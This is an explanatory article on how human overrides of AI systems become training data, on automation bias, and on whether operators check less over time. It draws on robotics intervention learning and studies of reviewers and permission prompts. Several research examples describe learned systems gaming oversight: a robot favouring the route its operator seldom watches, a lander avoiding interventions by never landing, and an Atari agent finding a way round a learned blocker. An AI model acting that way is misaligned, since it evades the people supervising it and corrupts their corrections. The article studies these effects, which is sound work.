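# Learning from human overrides: does deference between operators and AI systems shift over time?

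## What is an override, and how does it become training data?

An override is a person's decision to replace, reject or interrupt what an automated system has proposed or is doing. Overrides happen wherever software makes the first attempt at a decision and a person checks it. For example, a doctor might decline a recommended drug, a programmer might delete a suggested line of code, or a loan officer might approve an applicant whom the software had marked for refusal. Older kinds of automation behaved the same way after an override as before it, but developers of machine-learning systems can add overrides to the data from which the system learns. The next version then reflects the person's corrections, and the person has to work out again when to rely on it. Over months or years, this could change how carefully people check the system and how readily it takes correction.

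At a motor insurer, for example, software might read each claim and propose a decision, such as paying £1,800 to repair a door and front wing. A clerk is the *operator*, the person who reviews the system's proposals and can change or stop them. If she lets the £1,800 stand, that is an *acceptance*, whether she studied the photographs or only glanced at the total. If she cuts the payment to £1,400 because she notices that the dent in the wing had rusted long before the collision, that is an *override*. Refusing the claim outright or halting a payment that the software has already begun is also an override. A *label* is the answer attached to a case in training data, which the model learns to reproduce; here it would be a sum of money. *Retraining* means updating a deployed model on data collected since it went into use.

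### The loop

In *Learning from Disagreement*, a framework for clinical software by Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), a clinician can accept the system's recommendation, modify it, or reject it and do something else. Modifying and rejecting are both overrides.

Next, the software logs what happened. Singh and colleagues' record for each case holds the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response, the action taken, the clinician's identity, the payment contract in force and the patient's outcome some weeks later, which is more than most logs hold. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for recording work that people and AI systems share, write that a human edit is often recorded only in application code, chat threads and ticket comments. They propose storing each override as an event with the exact change, the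 reason for it and a few searchable tags. Another field shows whether the reviewer kept the system's underlying decision and only improved how it was expressed, or replaced the decision. In one invented example, a claims reviewer rewrites the explanation of a customer's cover without changing the decision on cover. In another, a senior handler removes pre-existing damage from a settlement, much as the clerk did.

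Regulation gives firms a reason to keep such records. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance checklist for hiring software, includes questions on how the firm logs and traces overrides and whether human evaluations that differ from the system's output are used to update it.

In the third step, developers turn the log into training data, retrain the model and deploy the new version. An insurer might do this once a year, while Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does it several times a day. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that releasing a new version and collecting the responses to it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving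 Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours for Composer, the company's coding agent, which carries out longer programming tasks by itself. The cycle consists of collecting users' responses, turning them into rewards, adjusting the model and running tests that the new version must pass before release.

Finally, the operator adjusts. If the new claims software has learned to recognise old rust, the clerk may sensibly stop looking for rust and spend the time on something else, but she may also stop opening the photographs. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) warn in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* that people who trust a system more than its performance warrants rely on it too much, and people who trust it too little may not use it at all. Either way, the next round of the loop begins with different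 proposals and a clerk who reads them differently.

### From the log to the training data

Developers can use an override in training in several ways. The simplest is to add the claim to the training set with £1,400 as the corrected label, so that the model learns to give similar answers to similar claims. Honeycutt and colleagues also describe a more detailed form of correction, in which the person corrects the system's stated reasons as well as its answer, for example by changing which words in a text it treats as evidence of the topic.

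A demonstration shows how to do the task as well as what the result should be. If the clerk takes over the claim, asks the garage for a second estimate and writes to the customer herself, the model can be trained to imitate the whole sequence.

A preference is a comparison, such as judging £1,400 better than £1,800 for this claim. Developers usually use such comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots to produce what people rate highly. In standard RLHF, a person typically chooses between two outputs that the system wrote. Singh and colleagues observe that an override can be more informative, because the operator supplied the better option and the system might never have offered it.

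A penalty is only a number. To illustrate the idea behind Tab, Jackson and colleagues assign a reward of 0.75 to a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 to one the programmer rejects, and zero when the system shows nothing. With those values a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above one in four. (The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated.)

The clerk's single correction could enter the data in any of these ways, and the choice affects what the system can learn from it. For example, a penalty on £1,800 doesn't show whether the right payment was £1,400 or nothing.

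None of them includes her reason unless somebody records it separately. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons a clinician may override a recommendation, and each has a counterpart in the claims office. The clerk may know something that is not in the file. She may have the same facts as the software but weigh them differently. She may agree that the car needs an inspection but have nobody free to send. A company rule may forbid what the software proposes. Or she may doubt her own ability to handle the claim as recommended, and pass it to a specialist to be safe. The override is a plain disagreement with the system's judgement only when she weighs the same facts differently, but all five look alike in a bare log. Shahid and colleagues warn against automatically treating overrides as ground truth, since reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or in a hurry.

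Acceptances go into the data too, often as correct answers. When the clerk lets the £1,800 stand, the claim may enter the training set with £1,800 as its label, or the model may be rewarded for proposing that figure. The entry does not record whether the clerk checked it. Singh and colleagues imagine a junior clinician who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations out of habit. Her acceptances look like agreement but contain almost no information about whether the recommendations were good. A *contaminated label* is one that the model's own earlier output helped to produce. An unchecked acceptance is the clearest case, because the model is trained on its own figure as though a person had worked it out.

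The designers of a system must decide what counts as an acceptance. In many offices, a proposal goes through if nobody objects. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building a training loop around a code editor, instead treats silence as rejection. Pressing Tab counts as acceptance, while ten seconds without a press, or any other edit, counts as rejection. The training data therefore record a rejection even when the programmer has only stepped away from the desk.

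### Who defers to whom

Deference runs in two directions. *Operator deference* is the clerk's tendency to go along with the system. *System deference* is the system's tendency to yield to her orders and corrections. It does this when it stops a payment she halts, keeps her £1,400 instead of restoring its own figure at the next stage, or leaves a claim alone once she has taken it over. One can change without the other. A clerk who approves everything may be using software that would follow her corrections immediately if she made any.

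Managers can also shift the balance by changing how much the clerk reviews. Shahid and colleagues describe three modes of operation. In shadow mode, the system's output is recorded but not sent to customers. In trial mode, a person reviews every result. In production mode, company policy determines which results a person reviews. Their sample rule for moving a system to the next mode requires, among other conditions, an override rate below a set ceiling, no critical incidents and a human sign-off. Under such a rule, a clerk who overrides less, for whatever reason, helps the system qualify sooner for a mode in which she reviews less.

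"Trusting the system more" can mean several things, each of which can change as the loop repeats. A numerical example helps distinguish them. Suppose the clerk reviews 200 claims, 20 of which the software got wrong. She overrides the software on 16 claims. Twelve of those overrides fix errors, and the other four change figures that were right.

- The *override rate* is the share of reviewed cases in which she overrides: 16 out of 200, or 8 per cent. The insurer can read it straight off the log.
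- The *detection rate* is the share of the system's actual errors that she catches: 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. The log cannot supply this, because somebody has to know which 20 claims were wrong. One way to find out is to plant *seeded errors*, known mistakes mixed in among the real cases.
- *Independence* concerns where her own errors come from. An independent judgement is one whose errors are not the result of having seen the system's answer. Suppose a fair payment is £1,000, the software proposes £1,800, and the clerk, who would have settled on £1,050 by herself, cuts it to £1,500. The log shows an override, and one in the right direction, but £450 of the remaining £500 error comes from her having seen the proposal.
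- The system's *willingness to yield* is how reliably it carries out her orders and corrections once she has given them. An override in the log shows that she intervened; it may not show that the software complied.

Singh and colleagues define success as the point at which overrides become rarer because the recommendations now reflect the judgement that used to lead people to override them. But the override rate would also fall if a clerk stopped checking the recommendations.

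### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the available evidence would have shown it to be wrong. The term took hold in research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", or a short cut that replaces looking for themselves. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, separates two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when a clerk misses a duplicate invoice that the claims software overlooked. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid without checking, or against contrary evidence, as when the software marks an invoice as fraudulent and the clerk refuses it although the garage's confirmation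 is in the file.

Pilots and their trainers had noticed the problem before it had this name. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, another NASA paper, Wiener and Curry (1980) observed that automating a control task turns the pilot into a monitor, and asked whether cockpit automation had already gone beyond the best level. They described an Eastern Airlines jet that was approaching Miami on a clear night in December 1972. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light that had not come on and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft slowly descended into the ground. Wiener and Curry also included a letter from an airline's training manager about good first officers who, after as little as eight or nine months on a highly automated airliner, showed "inactivity or complacency" when they moved back to an older type. The airline doubled part of their training. Wiener and Curry suspected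 that moderately reliable equipment might be the most treacherous kind, because it seems highly reliable and leaves the operator unprepared when it fails.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the difficulty, written about chemical plants and other process industries. It describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. The operators usually have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and automation undermines their ability to do either.

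Operators need skill to take over, and physical skill decays without use. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people most easily remember what they recall often. Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A monitor responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and is likely to need more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong. The first generation of monitors could draw on years of manual work, but Bainbridge doubted that their successors would have comparable experience.

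Watching is no easier, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for much more than half an hour on a display where very little happens. They also will not monitor a system closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's deepest objection was that the company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are right. She called this "an impossible task". Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the greatest spending on operator training.

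Not all of this applies to the claims office. The clerk has no valve to turn by hand, she can usually take her time, and on a claim like the one with the rusty wing she may well see what the software missed. But her skills can still decay without use, and her attention can still fade. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that rely heavily on technology, concluded that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

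Bainbridge was writing about controllers that did not learn from their operators, so they followed the same rules even when an operator's attention lapsed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends her argument to systems that do learn. It argues that a tired reviewer approves quickly and accepts explanations because they are fluent. If developers count those approvals as successes, training can push the system towards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review less likely the next time. The position paper presents this as a potential feedback loop and does not measure it.

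## What does a system learn from an override, and from the lack of one?

Most methods for learning from overrides come from robotics, where a person watches a machine and takes the controls when it goes wrong, which researchers usually call an intervention. Early methods used only what the person did at the controls. Later methods also draw conclusions from the time when the person doesn't intervene, but the reliability of those conclusions depends on how closely the person is paying attention.

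### Learning from takeovers

The simplest way to teach a machine by example is to record an expert and train the machine to copy what the expert did. But the machine soon gets into situations that the expert never met. A car trained on a good driver's recordings has plenty of data about the middle of the lane and almost none about the edge. If it drifts to the edge, it will probably make another mistake there, which takes it further from anything in the data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the machine errs with probability ε at each step along the expert's route, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε. With a 1 per cent error rate and 100 steps, that is a mistake at every step, compared with one in the whole run if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes.

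Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the developers use the demonstration to train a policy, which is a rule that turns what the machine observes into an action. They let the policy run and record the situations it gets into. The expert gives the right action for each one, and the developers add her answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat the cycle. Under certain assumptions, mistakes then grow in proportion to T instead of T². Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Training on more of the expert's laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track.

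DAgger records how an expert steers while she is not fully in control of the car. People steer by sensing how the car responds, and Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that the expert's steering gets worse when the car responds late or not at all. In their human-gated version, the expert watches and takes the wheel when she thinks the car is in an unsafe position, steers it back to safety, and then returns control. Only her actions during the takeover go into the training data.

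Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and a real one, each weaving between stationary vehicles. They started with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving, then collected 2,000 more in each of four rounds and fewer in a fifth, because by then the car was driving safely without help. This is an early case of overrides declining as a system learned. Kelly and colleagues also counted collisions and road departures in separate simulated test runs, so the evidence of improvement did not depend on how alert the driver was.

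HG-DAgger discards data from the stretches when the expert is not steering. If she looks away and the car clips an obstacle, the training data lack a useful correction but do not gain a false one. Her timing also affects the threshold of uncertainty above which the finished policy counts as unreliable. The method trains several networks, uses disagreement among them to measure uncertainty, and records the level each time she takes over. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these readings, so a driver who had become slower to react by the later rounds could raise it.

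### Silence as approval

Discarding the periods without an override wastes information, since an attentive driver who leaves the wheel alone is judging the driving. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues built a method on this idea, called Expert Intervention Learning. They assume that the expert regards some situations and actions as good enough. She does nothing while the robot stays within them, even if she would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as it leaves them.

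The algorithm uses this assumption to label parts of each run. It labels everything up to shortly before the takeover as good enough and the last part before the takeover as bad, and it treats the expert's own actions as examples to imitate. Training then aims to fit a cost function that is below a fixed threshold for the good-enough parts, above it for the bad ones, and lowest for the expert's action wherever she was driving. The method needs little of the expert's time. A car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about a minute of driving.

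This method relies largely on the expert intervening "as soon as" the driving stops being good enough. If the expert misses a skid and the car recovers by luck, the skid goes into the data as good-enough driving, and training lowers its estimated cost. HG-DAgger would have left that unwatched mistake out of its data. The £1,800 that the claims clerk accepted without checking also becomes a positive example if a developer counts her acceptance as a correct answer.

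Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, offer a more careful reading of silence. They point out that a person supervising a kitchen robot is likelier to step in when it rushes towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, and that she acts on what she expects the robot to do, because she can't see its next action in advance. In their model the chance of an intervention is

Φ(value of the person's own action − value of the action she expects from the robot − c),

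where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of stepping in. Silence can therefore mean that the robot is doing well, that she wrongly expects it to do well, or that intervening is too much trouble.

The algorithm learns her expectations from the data, but the researchers set c. This matters if a tired operator finds intervening harder than she used to. Suppose her own action is 1 unit better than the action she expects from the robot, and c is 0.5. She intervenes with probability Φ(0.5), or about 69 per cent. If fatigue raises c to 2, the probability falls to Φ(−1), or about 16 per cent, although the robot is no better. If the algorithm still has c set to 0.5, it can account for the drop only by inferring that she now expects the robot to do half a unit better than she would, and it would adjust its policy on that basis.

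### Interventions as a cost

Another group of methods treats the intervention itself as the thing to avoid. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, motivate the approach with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied her would learn to brake at the last moment, when the better lesson is to stay out of such situations. Their objective is to maximise the expected value of

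r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system receives no other information about the task. In their theoretical analysis Luo and colleagues use an equivalent version, with a reward of 1 for each step on which nobody intervenes.

Suppose the system receives a reward of −1 when the operator overrides it and 0 otherwise. If w is the chance that she is watching at a given moment, and p is the chance that she would step in if she were, the expected reward for that step is −w × p. When w is zero, every action scores zero, so a crash earns the same reward as a safe stop.

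Patchy attention can be worse than none. A delivery robot might have two routes. One crosses a busy yard, where the operator always watches and, being cautious, stops the robot one time in five although it is driving safely. The other runs through a back corridor, where the robot always hits the shelving but the operator checks the camera only one time in ten. If each stop counts as −1, the yard averages −0.2 and the corridor −0.1, so training favours the corridor. The robot would still stop whenever she told it to, but it would have learned to take the route she seldom watches.

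Luo and colleagues state that, to rule this out, the person's choice of when to intervene must track how badly the system is doing. In one of their experiments, a simulated supervisor trained a two-legged robot to walk. On a scale where a good reference walker scores 100, the supervisor itself scored about 20. The robot reached about 103 when the supervisor intervened at moments that a separate measure of quality identified as bad, but only about 19 when it intervened at random.

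People can evidently meet the condition on short, closely watched tasks. A real robot arm supervised by a human learned within six rounds, or about 20 minutes, to fit a peg into a tight hole every time, and within seven rounds to unfold a cloth 95 per cent of the time.

Even a fully attentive operator can convey too little. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) consider the set of all policies that minimize interventions. The set contains only the best policy if the supervisor objects to every departure from the best action, but if she objects only to one specific error, it also contains nearly all other policies, including ones that never do the task. In their demonstration, a simulated supervisor stops a lunar lander only when it descends too fast near the ground. Training on RLIF's objective produced a lander that avoided interventions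 by staying away from the ground.

Pronovost and colleagues fix this by adding a penalty for straying from the policy the system started with, and the lander then lands. They used simulated supervisors throughout, and the fix works best when the starting policy is already fairly good. If developers use this penalty to retrain a system repeatedly, starting each round from the last version, then the less an operator objects to, the more the last version's behavior determines the next version's.

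In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) removed the intervention cost from their method, HACO, and found that such costs have a purpose besides saving labour. HACO trains a simulated car to choose actions like those the human prefers, vary its behaviour where the human permits it, and keep the intervention cost low. The cost depends on how much the car's action differs from the human's at the moment of takeover. Over about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps of training, the human drove for roughly 8,300 steps, and the takeover rate gradually fell. The trained car completed 83 per cent of unfamiliar test drives by itself.

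Without the intervention cost, the car drove straight for the edge of the road. During training this had forced the human to take over, and her good driving had raised the estimated value of the actions that led to it. With a flat cost of 1 for every intervention, the car learned to stay at its starting point and not move at all. Li and colleagues blame delayed reactions, since a late takeover can penalise an action that was already putting things right. Both versions completed none of the test drives. (They ran some of these comparisons only once, with a single person, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the behaviour.)

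The way people overrode the car also affected the version that worked. They usually intervened by slowing the car down, and it learned to drive timidly, often giving way at junctions.

### Replacing the overseer with a model

Developers can also train a second model to do the overriding. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a reinforcement-learning agent to learn Atari games without making certain mistakes, which they called catastrophes. For about 4.5 hours per game, a person watched the agent play at reduced speed and blocked every catastrophic action. The researchers used the record of blocked and permitted actions to train an image classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person and oversaw the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

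| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more points by dying. If it dies at the right time, it repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing like this, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then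 checked the 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes. Twenty minutes of corrections, followed by retraining, cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

A person still watching the screen would presumably have noticed the Coyote trick. The Blocker had learned to imitate the overseer's decisions about the mistakes the agent made during her 4.5 hours of oversight, and the agent kept learning after she left.

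Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human time the method needs by multiplying the time to judge one frame, the number of frames per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Each informative override takes longer to gather as a system's behavior improves. Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, it attempted only about one in every 100,000 frames, and at that rate collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days.

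Overrides can't simply stop once the system has learned from them. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues compared an agent overseen by the Blocker with one that received a large penalty for catastrophes but was never blocked. The penalised agent never stopped causing catastrophes, which they traced to forgetting. As it went on learning, its chance of taking a catastrophic action at a given moment drifted between one in a billion and 30 per cent, and it had to make the mistake again to relearn the penalty.

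Newer work uses the learned overseer in other ways. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a model to predict when a human would step in and uses it to decide when to ask for help. The requests become rarer as the agent's actions come to match the human's. Such a model may not ask for help with mistakes of a kind the human never used to stop. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned agent to decide when to intervene in a robot's training and how to correct it, while a person can still override everything as a safety measure. Its human intervention rate counts only the steps that a person controls, so it can fall because software is intervening instead.

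### Pre-empting the override

Decision software can use past overrides to propose what the operator would have chosen anyway. Sun, Zhang, Hu and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, tested this in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese retail group, where an algorithm picks the box for each order and a worker packs it. Workers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution, and at other times they took a bigger box because the prescribed packing was too fiddly.

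The researchers trained a model to predict which orders would lead a worker to switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those orders in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the orders the model flagged, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers switched to a larger box from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and cut average packing time by 4.5 per cent. This is good evidence that learning from overrides can both reduce them and save work. Overrides can fall in this way even if workers check as carefully as before, because the software has already changed instructions they would have overridden.

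The same technique would also pre-empt bad overrides. If the claims clerk habitually cut payments to customers from one part of town, the software could learn to propose the lower sums itself. Her override rate would fall, and the log would show her and the software agreeing.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose learning from people only where they agree. They study a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. The county sees only for the calls it investigated whether a child later went into care, so a model trained on those outcomes learns nothing about calls that every worker would have closed. De-Arteaga and colleagues first train a model to predict the workers' decisions. If it gives a call less than a 5 per cent chance of investigation,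 they add the call to the training data and treat the workers' decision to close it as correct.

On the county's real records, covering 47,305 children, the change made no difference to overall accuracy because the workers closed few calls that consistently. It helped a good deal on partly artificial data, which the researchers built so that the workers were always right to close a call. They add that closer agreement between the model and confident staff "may help to build trust in the model", because people come to dislike a tool that contradicts them when they feel sure. They did not test this, and they left for later work the case where experts agree because they share a misconception. The extra trust would do harm in that case, because the staff and the model would make the same mistake and nobody would have a reason to override.

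### Intervention rates over successive rounds

Robotics papers from 2025 and 2026 generally report that robots need less human help after each round of training. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system in which people share control of several robots and the robots retrain on the corrections. Over three evaluation rounds, with retraining between them, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an older method. ARMADA's rate had more room to fall because it started higher, partly due to a feature that rewinds the robot after a failure.

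*Mulligan* (2026) reports 1,009 supervised episodes on three physical tasks, one of which was threading a nut. The robot and its operator together completed 98 per cent of the episodes, and the share of time under human control generally declined from round to round. That share was similar for Mulligan and the method it was compared with, although their robots had different success rates when tested alone. The amount of help people gave was therefore a poor guide to which robot was better. This may be because Mulligan deliberately has its robot practise situations that are hard for it, so the robot would need more help than its skill alone suggests.

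Human corrections vary in quality. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote robot operation supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. By the researchers' estimate of how well each action served the task, the person's action was better than the one the robot had been about to take in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. The lower figure is not far above chance. People also tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. If operators generally rely on that cue, they may be slower to catch a robot that is making steady progress towards the wrong result, and training that penalises interventions would favour robots that keep moving.

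## Do operators override less as they gain experience?

Most robotics studies follow the robot and not the person watching it, so they cannot show whether the person changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows the people who review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that are checked before they go in. When an AI coding agent has written the change, approving it is an acceptance and requesting changes is an override. Reviewers can also comment without doing either.

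Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of pull requests in the first tenth and 42.4 per cent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Between their earlier and later reviews, 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and 20 per cent did not change.

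Reviewers' comments on particular lines of code also fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut back most on commenting. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think this reflects a longer queue, not slower reading.

The researchers also collected reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects, to check whether the reviewers had become more lenient in general. The approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8 per cent in January 2025 to 29.1 per cent in June. The rate for the agents' code started lower, at 30.7 per cent, and reached 41.7 per cent by July. The agents' pull requests stayed about the same size throughout.

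Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that the agents deserved more trust. They may have had too much to review, so pull requests waited longer and eventually went through. Or they may have got used to approving and stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues lean towards this last explanation, habituation, because a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect just as carefully.

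The drop in comments is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Comments usually point out problems, so if the agents made fewer mistakes, reviewers would approve more and comment less even if they read every line as carefully as before. The comparison with human-written code doesn't rule this out, because better agents would raise approval only of the agents' code. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study's main gap is that it has no measure of code quality.

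Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, because improvements in the agents would show up as an effect of the date. Approval rose with experience for 65 per cent of reviewers and with the date for only 46 per cent. This is some evidence against the idea that approval rose simply because the agents improved. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, so the two effects are hard to separate, and experienced reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer tasks.

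### Permission prompts

Seeded errors avoid this difficulty, because the experimenter knows which proposals are wrong. The largest such test of people supervising a coding agent comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the agent Claude Code. In its manual mode, Claude Code stops before running commands or changing files and asks the user for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran.)

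The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a second AI model to approve or block the agent's actions. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and let through six that testers had blocked. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

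The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk, so a developer at work might check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care than they otherwise would. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people at different points in their sessions. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose those points. If testers who clicked through quickly also got through more prompts, part of the fall would reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt. Even so, the early figure of 17 per cent means that most of the failure was present before fatigue had much time to build up.

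Anthropic used the results to justify making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans from August 2026. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without stopping, and a test in which people do badly serves that interest. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully.

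People did much better in another experiment from August 2026. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, several of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Those who approved or refused each action individually stopped about 60 per cent of the overreaching actions, letting through 96 of 238. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but Yan's participants had only 18 actions to consider and supervising was their job, whereas the prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers during coding work.

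Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people reject only 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39 per cent of its plans, which set out what the agent intends to do before it starts. The same users are evidently willing to say no. A plan arrives once, when the user is already thinking about the task, and rejecting it is an easy way to ask for something different. A user may see forty permission prompts in a day, most of them for harmless commands. The difference in rejection rates doesn't by itself measure attention, since users may have good reason to reject plans more often than commands.

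Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners about their habits with AI agents in 18 interviews and a later survey. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that stopping to click every few seconds cancelled out the time the agent saved. People may not notice or admit their own carelessness, so the true share is probably higher. But 76.6 per cent reported checking more closely when the agent asks to write or delete files or to gain wider privileges, and 63.6 per cent when a request is unexpected. Part of what looks like carelessness is therefore people saving their attention for requests that could do damage. However, Anthropic's testers mostly approved commands of this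 kind, which suggests that people check risky requests less reliably than they report.

Some users remove the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets it run certain commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users have no prompts to reject, so statistics about how people respond to prompts leave them out.

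### From approving each step to interrupting

An operator who stops approving individual steps may still be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with around 9 per cent for more experienced users.

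Both can rise at once because they belong to different ways of supervising. A new user who must approve every step can reject a bad one before it runs, and so rarely needs to interrupt the agent while it works. An experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts when something goes wrong. In the claims office, an experienced clerk would no longer sign off each payment before it leaves, but would watch the payments go out and occasionally halt one. Her rejections at sign-off would drop to zero while her other overrides increased. A firm that counted only rejected proposals would conclude that she had stopped overriding.

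Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but Anthropic also lists other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And since the software asks for approval by default, some of the shift may only reflect people changing the settings to what they already wanted. Selection is also a problem, because the people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

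Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. If the same proportions held for them, they would be correcting or informing the agent in about three turns out of a hundred.

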